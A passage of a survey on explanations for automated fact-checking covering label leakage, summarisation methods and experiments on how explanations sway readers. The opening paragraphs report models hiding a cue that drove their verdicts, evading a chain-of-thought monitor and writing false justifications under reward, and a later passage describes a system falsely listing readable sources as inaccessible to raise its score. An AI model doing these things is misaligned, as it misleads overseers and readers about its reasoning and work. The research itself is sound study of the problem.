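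In Hale's case, accuracy conflicts with a presentable explanation. The name helps the model predict the label, so rewarding correct verdicts encourages the model to use it. But "Hale said it" is a poor justification, so the model is better rewarded for its explanation if it leaves the name out. It earns the most reward overall by using the name to reach its verdict and writing about unemployment in its explanation. A label-first model can do this without losing accuracy, because nothing it writes afterwards can change the verdict. Hiding the name's influence is harder when the model writes the text first and needs it to work out the answer. Mowshowitz notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so.

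Rewarding only the answer doesn't ensure that the explanation reflects how the model reached it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which models received hints about the answers to questions. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, but not the justifications, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. However, the 25% figure may understate how much the text reveals. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them.

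Using another model to score explanations, as Si and colleagues do, adds a further risk, because a persuasive text can mislead that model too. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another OpenAI model. It missed 19% of the model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain the difference or state how many cases the comparison included. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors.

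None of these training methods checks an explanation against what would change the verdict. Training could include such a check by running the model on two versions of a claim, one attributed to Hale and one to Ortiz. If the verdict changed, only an explanation that mentioned the speaker would earn the reward. Li, Guo and colleagues' work on removed hints shows that a model can learn to predict the results of such experiments. But a model trained with this reward could still learn to mention only the kinds of influence that the experiments cover, and each new kind would need its own set of altered claims.

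## Summaries of journalists' fact-checks as explanations

A fact-check article gives the verdict a journalist reached after investigating a claim, and the reasons for it. A good summary of the article repeats the journalist's reasons, even if the model based its own verdict on something else, such as the article's dismissive tone.

### Hints in the journalist's wording

Alhindi and colleagues created LIAR-PLUS to test whether a classifier does better when it also receives the journalist's justification. They deleted sentences that named the verdict. Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) note in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* that these sentences would have made the task trivial.

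Deleting the stated rating leaves hints of it in the justification. One claim in the dataset is that Gwen Moore is Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress, having missed nearly 17% of the votes in one quarter of 2012. In the justification, PolitiFact confirms the figure with the word "indeed", accuses Moore's opponent of "cherry-picking", and adds that she was still the most absent over a longer period. A reader who knows nothing about attendance in Congress could guess from this that PolitiFact rated the claim mostly true.

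Atanasova and colleagues measured how much such text helps by training the same kind of verdict model on the claim plus different parts of the article.

| Text given with the claim | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The journalist's justification | 0.443 |
| The ruling comments | 0.313 |
| Four sentences from the ruling comments, chosen for overlap with the justification | 0.300 |

The justification is about a tenth as long as the ruling comments, yet it gives a much higher score. Having less irrelevant material could explain part of the difference, but the four selected sentences are also short and gave the lowest score. The main thing they lack is the journalist's closing assessment. This comparison is rough, since the selected sentences share only some of the justification's content. Alhindi and colleagues' own classifier, an older type of network, reached 0.37 with the justifications.

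These hints are fine in a justification written for readers, who should be able to infer the verdict from it. They become a problem when a classifier receives the text as evidence, because its score then partly measures how well it recognises a journalist's opinion.

### Evidence that exists only after the fact-check

The ruling comments have a similar problem, because the journalist wrote them as part of the same article. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue that realistic evidence must be sufficient to justify the verdict and must not contain information that existed only after somebody had checked the claim. They rate LIAR-PLUS as meeting only the first requirement. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation they surveyed met both.

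Collecting evidence with a search engine doesn't prevent leakage. MultiFC is a dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from Google searches. Glockner and colleagues used a program to check 16,244 of its misinformation claims and found leaked evidence for 69.7% of them. One search result contains the words "The Truth: The story is a hoax". They also checked by hand 100 claims for which the program had found no leak, and 32 of these had leaked evidence, so the true share is probably close to 80%.

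They then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results without the claim. It predicted 59.2% of the ratings correctly where the program had found leaked evidence and 23.0% where the program had found none. The two groups contain different claims, but leaked evidence still made a difference when they tested the model on the same claims with and without it. The model evidently relied largely on other people's verdicts.

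A summary can repeat a fact-checker's verdict. In *Automated Evidence Collection for Fake News Detection*, Rawat and Kanojia (2021) searched the web for evidence about posts on COVID-19, summarised the closest sentences with T5 and gave the summaries to a classifier. One post states that there is no evidence of children dying because of a COVID-19 vaccine. Its summary includes a fact-checker's conclusion, "PolitiFact found no evidence that anyone has died from complications".

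In this case the summaries barely improved classification. The best classifier had an F1 of 99.25 with them and 98.92 without them, a difference of about seven posts out of 2,140. It could label almost all the posts from their wording alone, so even an accurate summary of the evidence may have had little influence on the verdict.

Deleting the leaked evidence would not be enough, because often nothing else refutes the claim. For example, one false claim was that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before anyone checked it, no reliable source had any reason to report that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines would use squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

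Glockner and colleagues looked at how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims. The evidence directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, the journalist had to know what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. Journalists refuted five more because no trustworthy evidence supported them, and one entirely on the basis of experts' statements. Johnson's oil-spill claim belongs with the first 20, since a published list of blowouts already included the two from 1970.

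The surveyed systems searched for evidence using only the content of the claim, which cannot establish where the claim came from. A model that summarises a journalist's finished fact-check is given this information in the article. Its summary may therefore contain an argument that the model could not have constructed from the original sources.

### A classifier beside a summariser

Kotonya and Toni used finished articles too, but gave the two tasks to separate models. Their system for PUBHEALTH has three steps:

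1. Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, ranks the article's sentences by their similarity to the claim.
2. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, reads the claim and the top five sentences and predicts one of the four labels.
3. A summariser that has already learned from news summaries reads the claim and all the article's sentences, and writes the explanation.

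The summariser can therefore use a sentence that the classifier never received. A plain BERT model classified better with the top five sentences (macro F1 of 63.9) than with the whole article (56.5).

They trained one summariser on PUBHEALTH and another on an equal number of fact-checks and news articles about other subjects. The health summariser had a ROUGE-L of 26.99 and the general one 26.27, compared with 24.18 for the first three sentences of the article. Because the reference texts came from such different sources, Kotonya and Toni did not want to rely on ROUGE alone and defined three further criteria. Here $C$ is the claim, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are sentences of the explanation, and $\models$ means "entails":

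- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence entails the claim ($e_i \models C$).
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence contradicts the claim ($e_i \not\models \neg C$).
- **Local coherence:** no two sentences contradict each other ($e_i \not\models \neg e_j$).

The first two criteria compare the explanation with the claim, and the third compares the explanation's sentences with one another. None compares the explanation with the evidence in the article, so an invented sentence can pass all three, and none involves the classifier. Kotonya and Toni describe global coherence as fitting both the claim and its label, but their definitions do not include the label. They leave agreement between the explanation and the predicted label to future work.

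The criteria also work badly for false claims, which a good explanation should contradict. One claim in PUBHEALTH is that children who watch at least 30 minutes of the cartoon "Peppa Pig" a day are 56% more likely to develop autism. The journalist's explanation is that neither the supposed Harvard study nor its author exists. This does not entail the claim, so it fails the strong criterion, while a made-up explanation that affirmed the link would pass. To avoid penalising good explanations under the weak criterion, Kotonya and Toni count a contradiction as neutral if the claim's label is "false", but they make no adjustment for explanations that support a false claim.

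Five annotators judged explanations for 25 claims. The researchers evaluated explanations for the whole test set automatically, using language models trained to detect entailment and contradiction. The table gives the percentage of explanations that met each criterion. The automatic figures are from RoBERTa, one of those models.

| Explanations | Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
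| Journalists' | people | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| Journalists' | RoBERTa | 2.7 | 87.5 | 54.8 |
| General summariser | people | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| General summariser | RoBERTa | 0.7 | 84.6 | 50.2 |
| Health summariser | people | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| Health summariser | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 84.0 | 62.4 |

The human and automatic judges differ enormously on strong coherence, perhaps because the annotators had to judge whether an explanation was relevant to the claim, which is a much easier standard to meet than entailment. Kotonya and Toni consider the automatic check reliable for the other two criteria, where the percentages are fairly close but the rankings differ. People found the journalists' explanations the most locally coherent, whereas the health summariser scored highest with all three automatic judges. People also thought that the health summariser contradicted claims more often than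 the general one did, a difference that barely appeared in the automatic results. The human figures are uncertain too, since overall agreement between annotators ranged from 34% to 68% depending on the question and the type of explanation.

One pair of generated explanations contains errors that these scores don't detect. The claim is that under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital stays for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The journalist explains that the law has no such requirement. The general summariser gets this right but adds a true statement under "What's false", that no provision puts an upper age limit on Medicare coverage. It has copied a format that fact-checkers use to list the false parts of a claim. The health summariser writes that the law does not require Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible", which isn't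 what the claim was about.

### Copying, rewriting and house style

Russo and colleagues compared extractive and abstractive summaries more systematically, testing 960 combinations of settings. They used 6,451 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 1,838 from Full Fact, a British organisation. They kept only LIAR-PLUS articles with a proper concluding section, because justifications made up of an article's last five sentences had turned out to be poor. They also restored the sentences that state the rating.

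The table shows some of their ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100. In all three rows, the summarisation model Pegasus received the sentences most similar to the claim.

| Method | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the start of the article | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Copy the sentences most central to the article | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Copy the sentences most similar to the claim | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| Pegasus without further training | 18.9 | 19.6 |
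| Pegasus trained on fact-checks, without the claim | 35.0 | 23.4 |
| Pegasus trained on fact-checks, with the claim | 37.1 | 26.1 |

Without training data, copying the right sentences worked better than rewriting them. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) reports that *Extractive and Abstractive Explanations for Fact-Checking and Evaluation of News* (2021) found a similar result on LIAR-PLUS when it compared a sentence-ranking method with GPT-2. With training, rewriting was clearly better by this measure.

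Giving Pegasus the claim raised the score on both sites. On PolitiFact, some of the gain could come from copying, because justifications there repeat about 65% of the claim, mostly in the first sentence. Russo and colleagues warn that a text that only added "It is not true that" before the claim would get a high ROUGE score without explaining anything. But the gain was slightly larger on Full Fact, where justifications repeat only about 26% of the claim, so the claim seems to help the model decide what to write about.

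Changing the style of the articles had a much larger effect. Pegasus scored 16.8 on PolitiFact after training on Full Fact, and 19.8 on Full Fact after training on PolitiFact. Training a single model on both sites restored the scores to 37.0 and 27.2. Russo and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in style, not to worse explanations. Full Fact's justifications average about 30 words and PolitiFact's 114, and a model reproduces the form it was trained on.

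PolitiFact's format includes a rating at the end. For Full Fact's check of a claim that university applications had fallen by 4%, the model trained on PolitiFact gave the relevant figures and finished with "We rate this claim True". The rating happened to fit, but the models occasionally wrote that they rated a statement false when it was true, because that sentence is so common in the training data. This system has no classifier, so the rating is only part of the learned style. If a joint model learned the same pattern, its explanation could give one verdict while its classification head predicted another.

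### Starting from raw reports

Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a finished fact-check for every claim. When one exists, readers can already look up the verdict. An automated system would be more useful for new claims, which it would have to check using whatever other people have published.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, created two datasets for this situation. RAWFC uses claims from Snopes, and LIAR-RAW uses claims from LIAR-PLUS. For each claim they collected up to 30 web reports, leaving out fact-checking sites and anything published after the fact-check. They then retrained earlier models, including those of Atanasova and colleagues, on these reports.

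| Result | Ruling comments | Raw reports |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict macro F1, separate model | 0.313 | 0.265 |
| Verdict macro F1, joint model | 0.323 | 0.152 |
| ROUGE-2, joint model | 12.90 | 3.67 |
| ROUGE-L, joint model | 30.93 | 12.10 |
| ROUGE-L, oracle sentences | 39.26 | 22.61 |

Every score fell, and the joint model's macro F1 dropped below the one in six expected from guessing, which suggests that the input was not the only cause and that its training went wrong. The oracle sentences' score also fell sharply, because raw reports contain less of what the journalist eventually wrote. But the joint model's ROUGE-L fell from 79% of the oracle score to 54%, so the model was also worse at finding the relevant sentences.

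ROUGE may exaggerate the loss, because a good explanation based on other reports could use different facts from the journalist's. A model that starts from raw reports still learns to give the journalist's reasons, because Yang and colleagues label a sentence as explanatory if it resembles the journalist's justification.

*JustiLM* (Zeng and Gao, 2024) writes justifications from retrieved documents and uses the finished fact-check article only during training, as extra guidance. When each model had only a few examples to learn from, JustiLM did better than Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Atlas, a model that retrieves documents. Extending JustiLM to predict the verdict as well improved the verdicts by a large margin.

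*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) replaces the journalist's explanation with one written by annotators. For 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, annotators collected evidence from the web as questions and answers, excluding anything published after the claim, and wrote a justification of how the answers lead to the verdict. The reference texts therefore describe how a person gets from the collected evidence to the label. Agreement on the verdicts was substantial, with a kappa of 0.619 out of 1.

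These precautions apply to the evidence, not to what the model learned in training. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got 53.2% of the verdicts right on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims without any evidence. InFact, which uses GPT-4o with a store of web pages, got 72.4%. GPT-4o may have inferred some verdicts from the wording of the claims, and its training data may have included some of the fact-checks. If the model learned a verdict in training, a summary of retrieved pages might not explain why it gave that verdict.

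Recent models write much better prose than those of 2022, but some of the newest experiments skip the hardest part, reaching a verdict, by giving the model the verdict. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), language models write a justification from a claim, its verdict and previously extracted evidence. Another language model scored the results at roughly 86 to 95 out of 100 for coherence, correctness and completeness. These scores indicate how well a model can argue for a verdict it was given, but not whether it could have reached that verdict itself.

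*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a similar experiment with whole articles. Systems in the CheckThat! competition received a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the sources they had cited, and had to write the fact-checking article. Four automatic scores measured whether the text agreed with the original article, cited its sources precisely, cited them completely, and covered all the evidence. Truong and Tian's system, based on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.428 and came third of nine, while a simple prompt to GPT-5-mini averaged 0.272.

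Over 90% of that improvement comes from evidence coverage, which rose from 0.329 to 0.902. Much of this rise comes from how the program handles citations. If the model mentions a source without citing it properly, the program adds the citation at the end of the article. It also sets aside documents that are nearly empty or have little in common with the claim, then lists them under the sentence "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed". This is untrue of some of them, which the program could read but classed as irrelevant after comparing at most their first 256 tokens with the claim. Truong and Tian acknowledge that the step exists to raise the score and does not reflect real use of the sources. They also note that professional fact-checkers preferred human-written articles to those of QRAFT, a more elaborate system in which several GPT-4o agents plan, write and edit.

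Because these systems receive the verdict, their results don't measure how much worse justifications get when a model must judge a new claim itself. The comparison between ruling comments and raw reports measures this more directly, but only for much weaker models.

Even the right sources may not contain the justification for a verdict. Glockner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which annotators read passages that Snopes had quoted as evidence. In 45.5% of cases, the passage neither supported nor opposed the claim. Most of the claims were false, yet more passages supported the claims than opposed them. Journalists often quote the source of a claim before showing what is wrong with it, so the refutation lies in how they connect the passages, and a model that only summarises the passages will miss it.

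### Three separate demands

Researchers often ask whether an explanation is "good" or "faithful" without saying what it should be faithful to. An explanation can be true to the evidence, consistent with the verdict, or faithful to the model, and meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others. The summary of Senator Hale's unemployment figures is true to the evidence and consistent with the verdict "false", but it is unfaithful to the model, which relied on her name. Suppose another model misreads the current rate as 8% instead of 5% and therefore rates her claim true. If it explains that unemployment doubled from 4% to 8%, the explanation is consistent with its verdict and faithful to its reasoning, but untrue to the evidence.

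Extractive summaries are fairly true to the evidence, since every sentence comes from the source, but they can still mislead by leaving things out. For example, Full Fact checked a claim that COVID-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths in the UK. The sentences most similar to the claim repeat it and add that there had been just over 1,470 deaths following a vaccination, which sounds like confirmation. The abstractive summary by Russo and colleagues' system explains that a death reported after a vaccination doesn't prove that the vaccine caused it. However, abstractive summaries can also invent things, as their false ratings show.

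An explanation that accurately reflects raw reports can still be false. Glockner and colleagues checked a sample of 100 false claims by hand and found that 40 had evidence supporting them. For 35 of those 40, the evidence was itself misinformation.

A good summary of a fact-check will usually be consistent with the journalist's verdict, so it will match the model's verdict only when the two verdicts agree. Kotonya and Toni's best classifier labelled 69.7% of 1,183 test claims correctly and got about 358 wrong. Even if their summariser had reproduced every journalist's explanation perfectly, the explanations for those 358 claims would have supported a different label from the one the model predicted. Better summaries would make this mismatch easier to see. A system that is given the correct verdict and writes its explanation to support it avoids most of this problem.

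None of the summarisation results above shows that the explanations are faithful to the model. There is little reason to expect faithfulness in Kotonya and Toni's system, because the classifier and the summariser are separate models that read different selections of text. Yang and colleagues' system comes closer, since its verdict head receives the selected sentences along with the claim and all the reports. When they removed sentence selection and retrained the model, macro F1 on LIAR-RAW fell from 28.9 to 23.7. The selected sentences therefore help on average, but the verdict on any particular claim may still have depended on other parts of the input. Testing this would require changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the intervention tests described earlier.

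One reply is that a publisher may need only the first two. People who read a fact-check want to know whether the claim is true and what the evidence is. If the evidence is accurate and the verdict follows from it, the argument is sound however the author reached the verdict. A reporter may suspect a claim because the politician who made it has been wrong before, then find statistics that refute it, and nobody expects the article to mention the suspicion. When a professional supplies the verdict, as in Truong and Tian's experiment, the model has no verdict of its own to explain.

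This reply is reasonable for a single article if an editor has checked it against its sources for omissions as well as errors. It is weaker for a system that produces thousands of verdicts. Many political claims are partly true, and a model could support either "half-true" or "mostly false" with accurate sentences from the same article. If it gave Hale the harsher rating and Ortiz the milder one whenever the evidence was mixed, each explanation could still be accurate and consistent with its verdict. An editor checking them one at a time would miss the bias, which would show only if somebody compared many ratings or swapped the names.

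## How explanations affect readers and fact-checkers

Most readers just read an explanation and decide whether to believe the claim, without checking the explanation against its sources as an editor would. Researchers have therefore tested whether people decide better with an explanation than without one.

### E-BART's readers

Brand and colleagues tested E-BART's explanations on Mechanical Turk with 26 true and 26 false claims from FEVER. One group saw only the claims, and the other also saw the explanations but not E-BART's verdicts. Each worker judged two true and two false claims, and ten workers in each group judged each claim.

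| | Claim only | Claim and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims believed | 122 of 260 | 93 of 260 |
| True claims rejected | 34 of 260 | 47 of 260 |
| Accuracy of individual judgments | 70% | 73% |
| Accuracy of majority votes | 83% | 90% |

(Brand and colleagues give 0.74 for individual accuracy with explanations, but their counts come to 380 correct judgments out of 520, or 0.73.)

They conclude that the explanations made people both more accurate and more sceptical. The counts are better evidence of scepticism than of accuracy, because people who read the explanations believed 29 fewer false claims but also rejected 13 more true ones. The group without explanations called 67% of the claims true when only half were, so explanations that only made readers more suspicious would still have improved accuracy.

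Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. It measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they answer "true":

$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims accepted}) - z(\text{share of false claims accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and a $d'$ of 0 means people can't tell the difference. $d'$ is 1.20 without explanations and 1.28 with them, a small improvement. If $d'$ had stayed at 1.20 and people had only become more sceptical, accuracy would still have risen to about 72%. On this model, more than half of the gain in accuracy comes from scepticism.

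The majority votes reflect only the benefit of this scepticism, which was that four more false claims were rejected. They don't reflect the extra rejections of true claims, because a majority in both groups still accepted each of the 26 true claims.

Brand and colleagues report that both gains in accuracy are statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with the counts, because each gain is only a little over one standard error if the judgments are independent. The drop in false claims believed is about 2.6 standard errors.

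The experiment had no group that read the evidence itself, so it can't show whether a summary works better than the evidence it summarises. It also can't show any benefit from joint training, because the workers never saw E-BART's verdicts and the same sentences from a separate summariser would have had the same effect on them.

### When the explanation is wrong

Brand and colleagues did not report how readers fared when E-BART was wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined this with explanations from ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to write claims intended to fool other people. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each, half of them true. ChatGPT received ten retrieved Wikipedia passages before it wrote each explanation, and its verdict was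 right for 78% of the claims.

| What readers saw with the claim | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | – | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |

The columns give the readers' accuracy, and the last two split the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict. Overall, explanations helped readers about as much as passages did, and readers took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew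 nothing about the topic and trusted it.

Readers who resisted a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation gave a verdict of false on the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but included the facts that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Training a model to make its explanations agree with its verdicts can therefore remove a warning sign for readers when the verdict is wrong.

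Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue for both verdicts and showed readers the two texts side by side. This raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. ChatGPT could argue too convincingly for the wrong verdict. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins by stating that he did, although he ranked fifth. At ChatGPT's actual error rate, overall accuracy with both arguments would be about 69%, lower than with the single explanation or with the passages. Adding the passages to a single explanation did not reliably improve accuracy either.

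Whether explanations beat passages on average depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of correct explanations and the accuracies in the table stay fixed, explanations do better when

$$0.87p+0.35(1-p) > 0.79p+0.54(1-p)$$

which holds for $p$ above about 0.70. With a model that is right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would score about 84% and readers of passages about 78%. A better model could therefore make explanations the better choice overall while each remaining error misled people as much as before. These are rough figures, since each reader saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, and people may treat a more reliable system differently.

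A wrong label also misleads readers more when it comes with an explanation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, gave GPT-3 twelve examples from LIAR-PLUS and had it argue that headlines were true or false. They kept the best arguments, and participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing the system's answer. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. A label-first model that predicts the wrong verdict is in much the same position as GPT-3 was, because it then has to argue for that verdict.

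Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This comparison may be biased against honest explanations, because an explanation that confirms a correct belief has less room to change it. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by one point but down by three.

### Experiments with newer models

Explanations also made people too willing to accept a model's answers in a study of data extraction, where a model fills in a table from a document and a person checks each entry. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had 162 people each check 15 answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 70% of the answers were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model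 from OpenAI.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but the kinds of error differed greatly. People shown explanations accepted nearly every correct answer, but also most of the wrong ones. People shown paragraphs caught most of the wrong answers but rejected about one in six correct ones. The explanations harmed people's judgments most when answers drew on several parts of the article, such as its main finding, and made little difference for simple facts like the study's location.

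Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants, however, read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Their trust would have been reasonable if the model had been checking. The result is better evidence about explanations written to defend an answer than about independent checks, but a fact-checking model that writes its verdict first also writes an explanation to defend it.

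*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation for answers to hard science and maths problems. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. For each of eight problems, participants had to say whether R1's answer was right, which it was half the time. Each group had 25 people, all with a high-school education, so that they could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems.

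| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided version led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation. In their figures, however, the summary of the trace also did both, though by less. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about one standard error. Compared with the one-sided argument, the two-sided version led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, as in Si and colleagues' experiment.

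The last column gives the share of explanations that people said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had finished. R1's own trace scored lowest. A trace may not be faithful, but R1 wrote this one before answering. People's sense of understanding a model is evidently a poor guide to whether a text describes what the model did.

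### Keeping the evidence within reach

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a fact-checking experiment. In it, 208 people saw claims from professional fact-checking sites, along with a verdict from the open model Qwen2.5-14B and how certain the model was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Everyone could click to open the two evidence documents on the same page. They then had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

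People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither, but these differences are not significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helps people judge more critically, and that explanations that quote it make mistakes easier to spot. Some participants reported finding errors this way. But every group had the evidence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether access to it made the difference. People could also choose more research without deciding that the verdict was wrong, which probably made it easier to be cautious than in the other studies.

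The explanations reduced checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Even the lower rates are high compared with earlier work. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, yet Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked the links only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same page seems to encourage checking, at least for crowdworkers with a short task and two short documents.

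### What fact-checkers ask for

Professionals have stricter requirements because they have to defend the result in public. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and journalists from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas in the summer of 2024. The group was small, but its members agreed on a good deal. The table compares their main requests with a four-sentence summary like those Atanasova and colleagues' model produces.

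| What fact-checkers want | What four sentences from an article supply |
|---|---|
| Primary sources, such as official data or court documents, that they can open | At best the name of a source |
| Each step of the check, so that others can repeat it | Findings, but rarely the searches behind them |
| The reasons for any uncertainty | Nothing about the model's uncertainty |
| A statement of what information is missing | Only what the journalist mentioned and the model selected |
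| More detail for complicated verdicts | Four sentences for every verdict |

All ten interviewees talked about linking to the sources, data and tools they had used so that readers could retrace the work. Readers could not do this from the journalist's four closing sentences on the oil-spill claim, which name neither the industry report behind the ranking nor the scientists who commented. With an extractive summary, unlike a newly worded one, a fact-checker can search the article for a copied sentence and read what surrounds it, though a link to the article would be more useful.

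Several interviewees found certainty percentages unhelpful. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another wanted the system to give reasons for its uncertainty, for instance that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. The uncertainty explanations in the 2026 experiment were meant to give such reasons, but some readers found them confusing. In one explanation, a piece of evidence was described as contradicting the claim, and then part of the same sentence was counted as agreeing with it.

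It is also unclear how much a summary helps experienced investigators. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which free-text explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not improve journalists' performance.

The interviewees disagreed about faithfulness. Some wanted explanations they could show to readers, even if those explanations didn't match how the system worked. An investigative journalist worried that such a system might be "hallucinating the methodology" and said she would need a lot of confidence in a tool before using it that way.

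Fact-checkers' articles also leave out part of how they reached their verdicts. Interviewees spoke of instinct and of recognising misinformation almost at once after years of practice. One said that research can be chaotic, whereas the published story has to proceed step by step. Models trained on journalists' justifications therefore learn to imitate arguments that have already been tidied up. Readers can accept such an argument from a journalist because the journalist cites evidence and colleagues check the article before publication. A model that learns only the tidy argument provides neither the citations nor the checking.

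### Helpful without being faithful, and the reverse

An explanation can help readers without being faithful. The summary of Senator Hale's unemployment figures corrects readers who believed her claim, even though the model based its verdict on her name. Two-sided explanations can help in the same way, although they are not meant to report why a model chose its verdict.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may be too technical to act on. One journalist they interviewed had used a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but had no idea what the paper meant. A faithful explanation can also mislead readers who can't check it, because it may accurately reflect a model's misinterpretation of the evidence.

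Experiments on readers can't replace tests of faithfulness, because rewriting a model's explanations to be more persuasive would change how readers respond without changing how the model reached its verdicts.
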